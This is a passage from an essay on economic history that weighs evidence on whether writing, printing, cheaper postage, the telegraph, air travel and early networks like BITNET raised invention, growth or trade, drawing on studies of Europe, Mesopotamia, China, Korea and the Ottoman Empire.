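Even if presses made some cities grow, Europe as a whole may have gained less. Towns grew only through migration, and the newcomers had to come from somewhere. Suppose two towns have 10,000 people each, and 1,000 people move from one to the other because it has a printer. The towns now have 11,000 and 9,000 people, and the gap in growth is

ln(11,000 / 10,000) − ln(9,000 / 10,000) = 0.095 + 0.105 = 0.20.

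That is as large as Dittmar's main estimate, and the total number of townspeople has not changed.

Dittmar estimates that printing accounted for 18 percent of European city growth in the 1500s, or 68 percent in his instrumental-variable estimate. Both figures assume that presses did not slow the growth of cities without them, and he says an online appendix gives evidence for this. The average city grew during the century, so migration between towns can't explain all the growth, and many migrants must have come from the countryside. The comparison could also understate the effect of printing if nearby towns gained because their merchants bought books from the printing city.

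In Dittmar and Seabold's draft, some of the firms that set up after a printer's death came from other cities, so part of one city's gain in printing was another's loss. Universities also competed for famous professors, and one who moved from Padua to Florence would raise Florence's count of scientists but not Europe's. There is some evidence that science grew overall, since the number of active scientists in the reference books was flat before 1450 and grew steadily afterwards, but those books depend on which names survived.

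The other difficulty is that cities grew in the 1500s some three centuries before income per person began its lasting rise. Cities could still have gained from printing. Where better earnings draw in more people, the newcomers compete for work and push wages back down, so a better technique leads to a larger town at much the same wage. Dittmar gives this as one reason for using city size, but his results are therefore evidence that printing cities had more people, and only indirect evidence that those people were better off.

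Wage data are too sparse to fill the gap. They cover 20 cities, only eight of which have figures from the early 1400s, and all eight had an early press. Dittmar's 2011 article reports that skilled workers' wages rose relative to unskilled workers' wages after presses arrived. His 2019 draft, which uses mostly Florentine wages, finds almost no change in that ratio between 1400 and 1600.

Early learning may have raised incomes only after a long delay. Curtis and de la Croix find in *Seeds of Knowledge* that regions where more productive scholars were born between 1000 and 1800 were richer in 1900. A 10 percent increase in scholarly output was associated with 1.4 percent higher income per person. This is a correlation, and prosperous regions may simply have produced more scholars. Knowledge also took time to become useful. In the English texts Koschnick studied, craft writers who borrowed from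 science gained nothing from it until the 1740s.

### What would settle the question

Population figures every ten or twenty years, from tax lists or parish records, would show whether a city's growth picked up after a printer arrived or had already begun. Figures for even a few dozen cities would help if some never had a press. Researchers could also compare the total populations of regions, including villages. If regions with more presses grew no faster than others, while towns near a new printing centre shrank, then most of the centre's growth came from people moving there from elsewhere.

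Wage data from cities without presses would be even more useful, especially for clerks and merchants' assistants, who would have used printed arithmetic manuals. If their pay rose first in cities that printed manuals, the case that cheaper transmission of knowledge raised productivity would be much stronger.

Another test would compare towns that got a press with similar towns that missed out by bad luck. Some early printers wandered from town to town looking for someone to lend them money, so there may be records of deals that fell through because a backer died or went bankrupt. Rosenberger uses a related idea for a later period in a doctoral thesis at Munich, comparing French cities whose booksellers could get encyclopedias wholesale from the publishers with cities whose booksellers could not, and finds that encyclopedias caused cities to grow. Several such tests agreeing on the size of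 the effect would be more convincing than any improvement to the Mainz instrument.

For science, the best evidence would come from universities that printing reached late and whose payrolls survive from before and after it arrived. If science professors' pay rose later there than in Italy, by about as many years as the press was late, printing was probably the cause, but if it rose at the same time, printing probably was not.

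## Why did writing and printing not bring the same results everywhere?

Cheap storage and copying of knowledge do not seem to be enough to speed up progress, because the societies that had them first did not pull ahead and stay there. Mesopotamia, roughly modern Iraq, had writing some three thousand years before northern Europe, and China had printed books about six centuries before Gutenberg, but the lasting rise in incomes began in Britain.

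### From tokens to tablets

People in Mesopotamia kept accounts long before they could write. They used clay tokens, each of which stood for a quantity of some good, such as a measure of grain. Shortly before 3300 BC they began sealing sets of tokens inside hollow clay balls, and sometimes pressed the tokens into the wet surface first, so that the marks outside matched the contents. The marks made the tokens unnecessary, and flat tablets with number marks replaced the balls. *Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024) dates the first true writing to about 3300 BC in Uruk, the largest city of the time. Unlike the number tablets, true writing could list people and combine many transactions in one document. Between 3,000 and 5,000 of the earliest texts survive, and the great majority are accounts.

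Some writers doubt that accountants invented writing. According to *Writing as bureaucracy vs. writing as magic*, Michael Erard argues that farmers used symbols for tallies, and priests used them for prophecy and spells, before states took them over. The tokens fit his argument because they are much older than Uruk. But administrators wrote most of the surviving tablets from the city.

Writing let people keep more records than anyone could remember. A temple storekeeper may remember what twenty farmers owe, but not two thousand, and when he dies his successor has to start again. With a ledger, officials could tax strangers and check on each other.

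Long calculations also became practical. A Babylonian tablet from about 1800–1600 BC gives the square root of 2 in base 60 as

1 + 24/60 + 51/60² + 10/60³ ≈ 1.414213,

which is within one part in two million of the right answer. Later Babylonian astronomers recorded the positions of the moon and planets for some six hundred years, far longer than any observer could live, and used the records to predict eclipses.

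For most of the history of writing, very few people could read or write. In early Mesopotamia, only palace officials could read, and only trained scribes could write. People outside the elite, such as merchants, began using writing after 2000 BC, more than a thousand years after its invention. Our World in Data estimates that only about 12 percent of the world's adults could read and write in 1820.

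### What researchers can measure about writing

Most of the measurements concern governments. Some large states, such as the Inka empire, managed without writing, but the political scientist David Stasavage found in 2021 that societies with writing were more likely to have a state. According to Benati and colleagues, this link was about as strong as the one between states and land suited to cereals. *The Written Word and the Development of the State* (Cheng, Stasavage and Wang, 2023) finds that societies near one of the places where people first invented writing were more likely both to write and to have a state. Most of the observations date from between 1800 and 1950, thousands of years after writing was first invented.

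Benati and colleagues studied 32 sites in Mesopotamia and western Iran from 3450 to 2900 BC. At fifty-year intervals, they recorded whether people at each site used writing, and what archaeologists have found of public buildings, walls, weapons and official seals. Sites that adopted writing had more and larger public buildings, and more of them had seals showing officials or organized work. Writing was not linked to walls or metal weapons.

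The results changed when the analysis accounted for who ruled. Writing had spread to towns run by religious elites, while towns run by family-based leaders kept using tokens and seals, whatever their size or distance from Uruk. After the adjustment for religious rule and other likely reasons for adopting writing, only one measure, the seals, was still linked to writing. Temples may have built large halls for reasons unrelated to writing. But if temples could build them because they kept written accounts, the adjustment would hide a real effect of writing. With only 32 sites, the data cannot show which explanation is right.

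Taxes may have come before writing. In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation*, Opie and Atkinson placed 868 cultures on a family tree of languages to estimate the order in which traits appeared. They report in *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago* that grain farming predicted both states and taxes, and they think states adopted writing to record the taxes. They call such tests of the deep past inherently uncertain.

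Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) made the broadest attempt to link early technology with later prosperity. For more than 100 present-day countries, they recorded which of 12 technologies people living there used in 1000 BC, including writing, wheeled vehicles and iron. They did the same for 24 technologies in 1500, including paper, books, woodblocks and movable type. Each country gets a score from 0 to 1, the unweighted average of its scores in five sectors.

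The 1000 BC score predicts the 1500 score well, with a correlation of 0.69, but explains only 3 percent of the variation in income per head in 2002. The 1500 score explains 18 percent, or 50 percent when each country's score is based on where its people's ancestors lived in 1500. On that version, the gap between the lowest and highest scores is associated with a 26-fold difference in income. The 1000 BC score has no reliable link with modern income after adjusting for distance from the equator and access to the sea.

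This is weak evidence about writing in particular, because the method builds writing into the score. Comin and colleagues drew their ancient data from an atlas of prehistoric cultures, and gave any area with written records of its own history the top mark for everything else, including wheels, metals and farming. They also recorded only whether a technology was present, so a country with a few dozen scribes counts the same as one where every merchant wrote.

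No study isolates the effect of writing on the rate of invention. People invented writing independently three times by Cheng and colleagues' count, or five or six by Benati and colleagues', and in Mesopotamia it came with cities, temples, irrigation and long-distance trade. Elites also chose whether to adopt it. Societies that left more records would also seem more inventive even if they were not, as with the lists of famous discoverers. Farming, pottery and copper smelting all came before writing, and nobody can estimate a yearly rate of invention for that period to compare with the rate afterward.

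### Printing in China and Korea

Chinese printers used woodblocks during the Tang dynasty, at first mostly for Buddhist texts. *Printing in China* (1963) lists some of the early evidence. A Japanese monk who left China in 865 took home rolls whose titles show that they were printed, and in 883 a courtier in Chengdu saw many kinds of printed books for sale. Between 932 and 953 printers issued the whole Confucian canon in 130 volumes. *The Woman Who Invented Notepaper* contrasts the scarcity of information about early Chinese printing with a rich tradition of writing about papermakers.

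Around 1040 a craftsman named Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay. The official Shen Kuo, who described the method, wrote that it was no quicker for printing two or three copies but extremely fast for hundreds or thousands. However, Chinese uses thousands of characters, while Gutenberg's Bible needed about 290 different pieces of type. Bi Sheng needed several copies of each character and more than twenty of the common ones. In the 1290s the magistrate Wang Zhen had craftsmen carve some 60,000 pieces of wooden type.

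Woodblocks had another advantage in any script, because they could be kept for reprints. A printer who used type had to take each page apart to set the next one, and set it again for a reprint. Suppose carving a page takes ten hours and setting it takes four. By the third printing, the type has taken twelve hours of work and the block only ten. Blocks also let a printer run off fifty copies, sell them, and then buy paper for fifty more, whereas a European printer had to guess the demand and pay for all the paper at once. The Jesuit Matteo Ricci, who lived in China from 1582 to 1610, thought that Chinese carvers cut a page about as fast as European printers set one, and that Chinese books were remarkably cheap. China therefore could copy books cheaply without Gutenberg's press, and its neglect of movable type can't by itself explain why its later history differed from Europe's.

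Korea had both metal type and an alphabet at about the time Gutenberg was setting up his press, but no printing boom followed. Korean printers cast metal type by the thirteenth century, and the oldest surviving book printed with it dates from 1377. King Sejong published an alphabet of 28 letters in 1446. Officials kept writing in classical Chinese for more than four centuries afterward, and the court printed small runs for officials and schools. An easy script and metal type were not enough without printers who could profit from selling books to the public.

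### What the Chinese did with cheap books

From 605, Chinese governments chose some officials by written examination, and during the Song dynasty (960–1279) the examinations, whose highest degree was the *jinshi*, became the main route to high office. Cheng and colleagues argue that woodblock books made this possible, because families who could not afford manuscripts could now prepare a son for the tests. Buddhist monks had developed woodblock printing to compete with Taoists and Confucians, and schools adopted it for secular texts. In medieval Western Europe the Catholic Church had no such rivals and little reason to make texts cheap.

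The resulting difference in government was large. The Song state raised around 10 percent of national income in revenue, against about 1 percent in England and France, although income per head in China was only about 50 percent higher than in England. The Song state had some ten thousand officials at court and in the capital in 1041, while the English Exchequer, which handled the king's money, had forty salaried staff at Westminster in the fifteenth century.

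To test the link, Cheng and colleagues compared Chinese prefectures. Those with more Buddhist monasteries before 845 later had more printing centres and more government schools, and more of their *jinshi* came from families without a recent degree-holder. The link appears only in prefectures that escaped an emperor's persecution of Buddhists in the 840s. This is consistent with monasteries having mattered, but some prefectures escaped because the central government didn't control them, and they may have differed in other ways too. Cheng and colleagues call their results suggestive.

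*Long Live Keju!* (Chen, Kung and Ma, 2020) traces the effects of the examinations (*keju*) to the present by comparing the number of *jinshi* per head between 1368 and 1905 with schooling in 2010 across 278 prefectures. Doubling the number of *jinshi* per head leads to 8.5 percent more years of schooling, or about nine months on an average of 8.7 years.

Prefectures with good schools today may always have valued learning, so Chen and colleagues use the distance by river to the nearest pine and bamboo, the main ingredients of ink and paper, as an instrumental variable. Where these were close, books were cheaper and more candidates passed the examinations. But a river prefecture near good timber could also have grown rich from selling it, and wealth alone could have improved its schools. Cheap books may also have taught many people who never sat an examination. The estimate would then overstate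 the effect of the examinations, though the gain would still come from cheaper transmission.

The study is therefore fairly good evidence that cheap printing materials affected who learned in China, and that the effect lasted for more than a century after the government abolished the examinations in 1905. The study attributes this persistence to several causes, including attitudes to education passed down in families and local school buildings. But it measures years of schooling, which show the spread of learning rather than new discoveries.

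### Explanations for China's late industrialization

What candidates studied for the examinations may explain part of the puzzle. The historian Ichisada Miyazaki counted more than 430,000 characters in the classics that a candidate had to memorize, which takes about six years at 200 characters a day. The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1995 that this drew talented people away from science. He thought China's large population had given it an early lead because more people at work meant more lucky discoveries, but that this was no longer enough once invention came to depend on planned experiments. In a working paper, Shi also finds that the examinations diverted talent from science and technology under the Ming and Qing dynasties (1368–1912), although they benefit innovation and new businesses in China today.

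This account has a problem with dates. Chinese craftsmen developed movable type, gunpowder weapons and the magnetic compass for ships under the Song, when the examinations became the main path to office. Defenders of the account can reply that the syllabus later became narrower. Even so, most craftsmen never sat the examinations, and it is unclear why the loss of some scholars would have stopped craftsmen from improving their tools.

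Other explanations hardly involve books. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), argued that the richest part of China was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. He attributed England's later lead to conveniently located coal and to imports of food and cotton grown on American land. Robert Allen has argued that British employers had more reason to invent machines because labour there was expensive and coal was cheap. Philip Hoffman emphasizes that rival European rulers fought constantly and paid for better guns. Two explanations from earlier sections, apprenticeship within clans and the distance between scholars and workshops, do concern how knowledge was passed on.

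Books also carried moral advice in China, including popular handbooks for keeping a running score of one's good and bad deeds. Yet China did not industrialize for centuries afterward, which is hard to reconcile with Hugh-Jones and Tvede's model, in which manners come before industry.

These explanations all account for the same single event, so that event gives no way to choose between them. China may also not be unusual, since Spain, Italy and Poland had printing presses by the 1470s and did not industrialize before Britain either.

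### The Ottoman press

Jewish printers were working in Constantinople by 1493, but nobody there printed books in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic letters, for more than two centuries after that. Many histories report that sultans banned such printing in the 1480s, in some versions on pain of death. The historian Kathryn Schwartz has questioned this, because the evidence comes largely from European travellers and no text of a ban survives. İbrahim Müteferrika founded the first press for Turkish books in 1727, according to Daktilo1984's *Osmanlıda Bir Meşruluk Kaynağı Olarak Ulema*, and had the sultan's permission.

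Müteferrika published seventeen titles between 1729 and 1742, mostly in runs of 500 or 1,000. Even if every run had been 1,000, he would have printed 17,000 copies in fourteen years, while Western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550 alone. The historian Orlin Sabev calculated from the stock in Müteferrika's estate that about two-thirds of the copies had sold by the time Müteferrika died. According to *Regulating the Literary Space*, only the bureaucracy used the press even at the start of the nineteenth century.

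A political explanation comes from Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012), in *The political economy of mass printing*. A ruler can collect taxes more cheaply if people think he has a right to rule, and the Ottoman sultans relied on religious scholars to persuade them. The scholars' authority depended partly on their control of written learning. Reduced to its simplest form, the argument is that a ruler allows a new technology only if

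Δ*R* > Δ*C*,

where Δ*R* is the extra revenue it brings and Δ*C* is the extra cost of ruling if it weakens the people who vouch for him. Guns did nothing to weaken the scholars, and Coşgel and colleagues note that the Ottomans were quick to adopt new military technology. In Europe, they argue, the Church's role in making rulers legitimate had weakened more than a century before Gutenberg, so kings had little reason to stop printers. The sultans allowed printing in the 1700s because by then they had found other sources of support. *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (2011) generalizes this into a model of why rulers block some useful technologies and later accept them.

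The model explains the timing and the difference between guns and books, but these are the facts it was meant to explain, so they are a weak test of it. A stronger test would require a measure of how much each sultan depended on the scholars, to see whether those who depended on them less were more willing to allow printing.

The alternative explanation is that few people wanted printed books. Readers were scarce, scribes met much of the demand, and many readers valued fine handwriting. Arabic letters join up and change shape within a word, so a full set of type was expensive. Müteferrika's unsold stock supports this view, and so does the history of printing in Mughal India. Jesuits showed the emperor Akbar a printed multilingual Bible in 1580. No ban on printing is known there, but printers issued few books in Persian or Urdu until the British period.

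Müteferrika's small output is harder to interpret because his 1727 permission allowed him to print dictionaries and books on subjects such as history and geography, but not on religion. Early European printers relied heavily on religious books, and Chinese printing began with Buddhist texts. Müteferrika's poor sales therefore show weak demand for the books he could legally print, but not necessarily for printed books in general.

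Weak demand may also have been a result of the delay. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development*, an article on the long-run effects of Ottoman rule in Central and Eastern Europe, attributes much of the region's later lag in education to the late spread of the press, though it describes printing as necessary but not sufficient for mass literacy. If so, the political and demand explanations support each other, because restriction kept books scarce, few people learned to read, and a press had few customers by the time the sultan allowed one. This could explain why lifting the restriction changed so little at first, but it doesn't show whether a press in 1500 would have found readers.

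### Few cases and many differences

The cases differ in much besides the date when copying became cheap.

| Place | Script | Who did most early printing | Main early customers | Rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | Latin alphabet | Private firms | Church, universities, merchants | Many rivals |
| China | Thousands of characters | Monasteries, then government and private firms | Believers, then examination candidates | Usually one emperor |
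| Korea | Chinese characters, and an alphabet from 1446 | Court and monasteries | Officials and schools | One king |
| Ottoman Empire (Turkish books) | Joined Arabic letters | One licensed press | Officials | One sultan |

China had cheap books for about eight centuries before Britain industrialized, so cheap copying does not lead to industry on its own, even over such a long period. Adding metal type and an alphabet was not enough in Korea, and having private printers was not enough in China.

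The comparison can't identify what was missing elsewhere. In the table, Europe stands out for having merchants among the customers and rivalry between rulers, but it would also stand out if the table had columns for coal, American colonies or the marriage age. With four places and dozens of differences, a historian can always find one that fits. The missing factor may also be a combination, such as an alphabet together with private printers, which only Europe had. Adding more countries helps less than it seems to, because neighbours copy each other. Korea's examinations and much of its printing came from China, so the two countries are not independent cases.

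How much the results seem to differ also depends on the date of the comparison. In Comin and colleagues' data, China scored 0.88 for technology in 1500 and Western Europe 0.94. By 1700, European cities with printing presses had grown faster than their neighbours, but Europe had not yet seen a modern rise in living standards. An observer then could reasonably have concluded that the press had made as little difference to ordinary incomes in Europe as in China.

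Comparing prefectures within China avoids some of these problems, because they shared an emperor, a script and an examination syllabus. Such comparisons can show whether cheaper paper and ink gave one prefecture more graduates than another, but not why China as a whole had no steam engines. Researchers could also compare people who spoke the same language on either side of the Ottoman-Habsburg frontier, where the Ottoman side had few presses and the Habsburg side had many. The frontier also separated two systems of taxation, law and landholding, so researchers would still have to show that the presses caused the gap in schooling or invention. One way would be to compare towns near the frontier that could buy smuggled or imported books with towns under the same ruler that could not.

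## Did faster messages raise invention or only trade?

Cheaper and faster messages clearly helped trade, and they helped distant researchers work together. The evidence that they increased invention is weaker. Most of it compares one place with another, so it can't show whether a whole country invented more. The data are still far better than for early writing or printing, because governments and companies cut the cost of messages on known dates and by known amounts, while newspapers and patent offices kept detailed records.

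### A penny for any distance

Until 1840 British postage depended on distance, and the recipient usually paid it. A single sheet cost 4 pence to go 15 miles, 9 pence for 80 to 120 miles and 10 pence for 120 to 170. On 10 January 1840 the Post Office began carrying any letter of up to half an ounce, anywhere in the country, for a penny. The price of a three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh fell from 39½ pence, or 10 to 20 percent of a professor's daily pay, to 2 pence. People in Great Britain posted 73 million letters in 1839, 151 million in 1840 and 312 million in 1850.

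The reform is a useful natural experiment because it cut the price of some letters much more than others. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to study science and invention. Scientists 15 miles apart saved 3 pence on each single-sheet letter, while those 100 miles apart saved 8 pence. If postage had kept people from learning about each other's work, the distant pair should have gained more. The steps in the old price list also help to separate the effect of postage from that of distance. A letter between London and a town 121 miles away by post road cost a penny more per sheet than one to a town 119 miles away, though the journey was almost the same.

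Scientists wrote a lot of letters. More than 4,900 survive from the physicist Michael Faraday's correspondence. In 1843 John Henslow, Charles Darwin's mentor, wrote to Rowland Hill about a scheme for Suffolk farmers to all try the same agricultural experiment. Henslow had sent out 100 copies of the directions, and said he could never have kept up the resulting correspondence without the penny post. Hill had campaigned for the penny post, so Henslow may have overstated its importance to him. Still, a joint experiment across a county is the kind of research that expensive postage would have discouraged.

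### Citing people farther away

To measure the flow of scientific knowledge, Hanlon and colleagues used the 389 articles that authors in Britain published in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* between 1830 and 1849. Authors at the time cited people, often by surname alone, so the team had to work out who each person was and where they lived. They found 1,251 citations of living scientists in Britain and grouped them by the towns of the citing author and the cited scientist. They left out citations between two Londoners, who could meet in person.

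In the 1830s, citations between two towns fell as the postage between them rose, roughly in proportion to

(old postage)^−1.198.

The exponent on the old postage rate went from −1.198 before the reform to −0.364 in the 1840s (−1.198 + 0.834). Before the reform, two towns with a 9-pence rate between them had about 38 percent as many citations as a similar pair with a 4-pence rate, and afterwards they had about 74 percent as many. Measured by the exponent, the reform removed about 70 percent of the disadvantage (0.834 / 1.198). The rest was probably due to distance itself.

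Railways may explain some of the effect. The first intercity passenger line opened in 1830, and by 1849 Britain had the main lines of a national network. Distant scientists could meet more easily in the same decade that they could write to each other more cheaply, and the main citation estimates do not adjust for this.

The estimates adjust for how many citations each town gave and received in each decade. This stops one town with a very productive scientist from distorting the result, but it also removes any change in the total number of citations. The estimated effect of the reform would go up whether a chemist in Manchester cited someone in Edinburgh instead of a neighbour or in addition to one. The citations are good evidence that scientists used work from farther away, but they can't show that anyone discovered more.

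### Patents outside London

Patents come closer to measuring invention. A patent belongs to one town and not to a pair, so Hanlon and colleagues gave each town a score for how easily its residents could write to people elsewhere. Slightly simplified, the score adds up the following for every other town:

(size and trade links) × (travel cost)^−1.3 × (postage)^−1.5.

Postage fell to one penny everywhere, so a town that had cost 4 pence to write to counts 4^1.5 = 8 times as much after the reform, and one that had cost 9 pence counts 27 times as much. Towns whose likely correspondents lived far away therefore gained most. The exponent of 1.5 comes from comparing letters to London from 98 towns near the steps in the old price list. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent range from just below zero to about 3.3.

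They then compared patents in the 1830s and 1840s across about 350 towns in England and Wales. Their two preferred estimates for a town that gained one standard deviation more than another are 0.075 and 0.114. They describe these as a rise of 2.2 to 3.3 percent in the average number of patents. However, they used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, which works in logarithms. Read in the usual way, the estimates mean

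e^0.075 ≈ 1.08 and e^0.114 ≈ 1.12,

or a rise of 8 to 12 percent.

The evidence is weak whichever reading is right. On the usual reading, the 95 percent range for the larger estimate runs from a 1 percent fall to a 27 percent rise. Without adjustments for population, transport and distance from London, the estimate drops to 3 percent and could easily be zero. When Hanlon and colleagues include rural districts that had no main post office, the estimate rises to 48 percent. Most of their estimates suggest an increase in patents, but its size is very uncertain.

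Even if the gain is real, some of it may have come at the expense of other places, as may have happened with the towns that had printing presses. An inventor who could write to London engineers for a penny might have stayed in Exeter instead of moving to the capital. Hanlon and colleagues excluded London because it produced far more patents than any other town, so their method would count Exeter's gain but not London's loss.

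The comparison could also miss a rise in total invention. Every town got the penny post, so any benefit that all towns shared equally cancels out. The average town outside London had about 80 percent more patents in the 1840s than in the 1830s. Cheap letters may have caused some of this increase, but railways also spread, towns grew, and English courts had become friendlier to patent holders.

Studies of other postal systems are harder to interpret. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2016 that American places with post offices later produced more patents, but they treated a post office as a sign of a capable government, which could help inventors in many ways. The British reform changed the price of letters and little else about government. It mainly helped people who could write, though, and a third of British men and half of women were still illiterate in 1840. On the third view, cheap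 postage would therefore have done most for people who were already educated.

### Cotton prices by cable

The effect of the telegraph on trade is much better established. Until 28 July 1866, steamships took 7 to 15 days to carry news between the United States and Britain. The transatlantic cable cut this to one day. Engineers had tried and failed for ten years to make a lasting connection, so merchants could not plan for the date it would open. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, compared daily cotton prices in New York and Liverpool, and shipments between them, in the years before and after the cable opened.

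Before the transatlantic telegraph cable, merchants who bought cotton in New York to sell in Liverpool had to rely on old news, so they often guessed badly what it would sell for when it arrived. In one case, demand had risen in England, but the New York market did not react until a steamship brought the news on 9 October, according to LSE Business Review's *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018). After the cable opened, the gap between New York and Liverpool prices was smaller and varied less from day to day, and average exports rose.

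Steinwender also checked that faster news was the cause. Before the cable, prices in the two markets were closer when ships happened to cross quickly. After it opened, prices moved apart whenever it broke down. Recovery from the American Civil War cannot explain these changes, because they were too brief and irregular.

She estimates that the telegraph was worth 8 percent of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters of this came from steadier price gaps, and the rest from more trade. Steadiness matters because the loss from a price gap grows with its square. In the simplest case, with straight supply and demand lines,

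loss = gap² / (2 × (slope of demand + slope of supply)),

where the slopes (ignoring their signs) measure how much the price changes with each extra bale. If the gap is 2 cents every day, its square is always 4. If it is zero on half the days and 4 cents on the others, the average gap is still 2 cents, but the average square is 8, so the loss is twice as large.

This gain came from selling existing cotton better, and Clark's arithmetic for books applies to it too. Cotton made up more than half of American exports. If cotton exports were worth, for illustration, 3 percent of national income, an 8 percent gain on them would be worth about 0.24 percent of national income. That is far more than cheap books saved their buyers, but still small given that the delay fell by roughly 90 percent.

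Steinwender acknowledges that the cable may have had longer-term effects that she did not measure. Clark and Robert Feenstra argued in 2003 that the telegraph helped production techniques move between countries. The cable may also have encouraged a new way of doing business. In 1886 a writer named Ellison credited it with the growth of cotton futures, contracts to buy or sell later at a price agreed in advance, because merchants could now sell cotton still at sea.

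### What fits in a telegram

Telegrams were short, so they worked best for goods that a buyer could describe in a few words. A buyer could order yarn by a number for its fineness, but might need to see a sample of a printed fabric first. The economists Juhász and Steinwender tested this in *Spinning the Web*, a 2018 paper on the nineteenth-century cotton trade. They found that when countries joined the telegraph network, their trade in yarn and plain cloth grew more than their trade in finished cloth.

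Companies had good reason to lay cables first to places with growing trade, so Juhász and Steinwender used the ruggedness of the sea floor as an instrumental variable. A rough seabed made a cable harder to lay and maintain, but should not have affected demand for printed fabrics. The benefit was largest for content that people could state completely in words, as the third view predicts.

They also found that the telegraph helped techniques spread, as connected countries imported more machinery and learned from the half-finished goods they bought. This is diffusion, like the gains that Juhász and colleagues found in Japan.

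The telegraph probably contributed to invention in another way, by training people who understood electricity. Thomson's *Did the Telegraph Lead Electrification?* examines the 5,300 American patents that 250 telegraph inventors received between 1836 and 1929. He argues that the industry's people, practical knowledge and networks were essential to later electrical inventions. Thomas Edison, for example, began as a telegraph operator. But this effect came from building and running telegraphs, and it would have happened even if nobody had sent a useful scientific message. A cut in postage has no such effect. Thomson's sample also includes only inventors, some of whom might have invented just as much in another industry.

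### Flights that carried people

Letters and telegrams carry only what the sender can write down, but aeroplanes carry people, along with their tacit knowledge. Stefan Pauly and Fernando Stipanicic studied the arrival of jet airliners in the United States, where journey times between places more than 2,000 kilometres apart fell by 41 percent on average between 1951 and 1966. They attribute about a third of the growth in patent citations to faster travel, and find that better access to other inventors' knowledge also led to new patents.

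The gains were larger in places that had been less inventive, which helped American invention shift towards the South and West. Some of these gains may have been research that moved from other regions. If jets let a company in New Jersey supervise a laboratory in California, it could hire new engineers there instead of at home. The South and West were also gaining people and industry for other reasons in these years. A study that follows places over time can adjust for some of this, but it can't easily rule out that some regions gained at the expense of others.

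In their 2020 paper *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, Christian Catalini, Christian Fons-Rosen and Patrick Gaulé studied how cheaper flights, rather than faster ones, affected American chemists. When a low-cost airline opened a new route, the number of collaborations between scientists at its two ends rose by 30 to 110 percent. Good scientists with weaker colleagues nearby benefited most.

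A new partnership does not necessarily add to the amount of research. A chemist with time for three papers a year who starts writing one of them with someone in another city still writes three, but that paper may be better because he can choose a partner whose skills or equipment his own department lacks. Catalini and colleagues found more high-quality and novel projects after the new routes opened, so at least some of the gain was probably real. As Hanlon and colleagues point out, new roads and air routes make it cheaper to move people and goods as well as ideas, so a change in postage is a cleaner test of communication alone.

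### Email between universities

BITNET, an early computer network, let universities exchange messages and files from 1981 onwards. In a 2008 study, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb compared American universities' connection dates with the papers their researchers published together in seven leading engineering journals. Universities collaborated more once connected. Middle-ranked universities gained most, largely by working with top-ranked ones.

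The effect was greatest for universities near each other, perhaps because people used email to continue work they had begun in person. The pattern would be harder to explain if email had simply replaced travel. A researcher could explain an experiment face to face, then email the corrected figures a few days later. On this interpretation, cheap messages were most useful to people who already had a way to pass on what messages leave out.

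Papers in seven journals are a weak measure of total research. Each journal publishes a limited number a year, so if middle-ranked universities got more papers in, other universities may have got fewer. In a 2010 study, Waverly Ding and colleagues avoided part of this problem by following 3,114 life scientists at 314 American institutions over 25 years. Scientists whose campus had BITNET published more, and women and people at less prestigious institutions gained most. But universities that connected early may also have been improving in other ways, and journals could still have been accepting their papers in place of others.

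Judging by patents, the internet seems to have mainly changed where people invented. Chris Forman, Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein compared American counties in *Information Technology and the Distribution of Inventive Activity*. From the early 1990s to the early 2000s, patents grew at about the same rate in counties that led in adopting advanced internet technology as in other counties. Early adoption went with faster growth only in counties that had relatively few patents to begin with. Patenting was becoming more concentrated in the counties that already patented the most, and the internet seems to have slowed this.

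That average result counts against the view that cheaper transmission speeds up discovery, but not conclusively. A firm in a county with slow connections could still benefit from ideas that other people had found online. As with the penny post, comparing places doesn't measure gains they all shared.

### Large cuts in cost, smaller effects

| Change | Fall in cost or time | Estimated effect | What the estimate measures |
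|---|---|---|---|
| Penny Post, 1840 | Single-sheet postage down 75 percent at 15 miles and about 90 percent at 100 to 170 miles | Patents 8 to 12 percent higher for each standard deviation of extra benefit | Invention in some towns compared with others |
| Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Delay down from 7–15 days to one | Gain worth 8 percent of cotton exports | Trade in an existing good |
| Jet airliners, 1951–1966 | Long journeys 41 percent shorter | About a third of the growth in patent citations | Spread of knowledge between places |
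| Low-cost flights | Lower fares on new routes | 30 to 110 percent more collaborations | Joint work between two places |
| BITNET, 1980s | Messages and files almost free to send | More joint papers, especially for middle-ranked universities | Who took part in published research |

Cheaper postage seems to have increased letter writing most, citations less, and patents least. After postage fell by three-quarters or more, the number of letters doubled within a year and quadrupled in about a decade. Citations between distant towns then rose substantially. But a town that gained two standard deviations more than another from the cut would have had only 16 to 26 percent more patents, and the true figure could be close to zero.

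One likely reason is that postage was a small part of what an invention cost. In 1830 an English patent cost at least four times what the average person produced in a year, not counting the inventor's time, materials and failed models. If an inventor spent 5 percent of a project's budget on letters, free postage would save at most 5 percent, the same kind of limit that applied to book prices after Gutenberg. A letter could still be worth far more than its postage if it contained the missing idea, but that would depend on how often inventors were stuck because they didn't know something that a distant person did.

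Low-cost flights appear to have had a larger effect than cheaper post, relative to the cut in price. If a new route halved fares, each halving would lead to 30 to 110 percent more collaborations. The cut in postage from 9 pence to a penny was more than three halvings, so patents would more than double if they rose at even the lower of those rates. The postal estimates are much smaller, although they measure differences between towns and not the full effect of the cut. Visits may pass on more knowledge than letters do, as the third view holds. Collaboration is also much easier to increase than invention, because two people can agree to write a paper together without having found anything new.

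### What would show that total invention rose

National or worldwide totals avoid the problem of invention that only moved from one place to another, but it is hard to tell why they change. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) estimates accumulated knowledge from citation networks covering 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million American patents from 1976 to 2020. It finds roughly steady additions each year, with no sign that the telegraph, the aeroplane or the internet led to a lasting acceleration. But the method depends on citations, and cheaper transmission changes how people cite. Without those technologies, growth might also have slowed as discoveries became harder to make.

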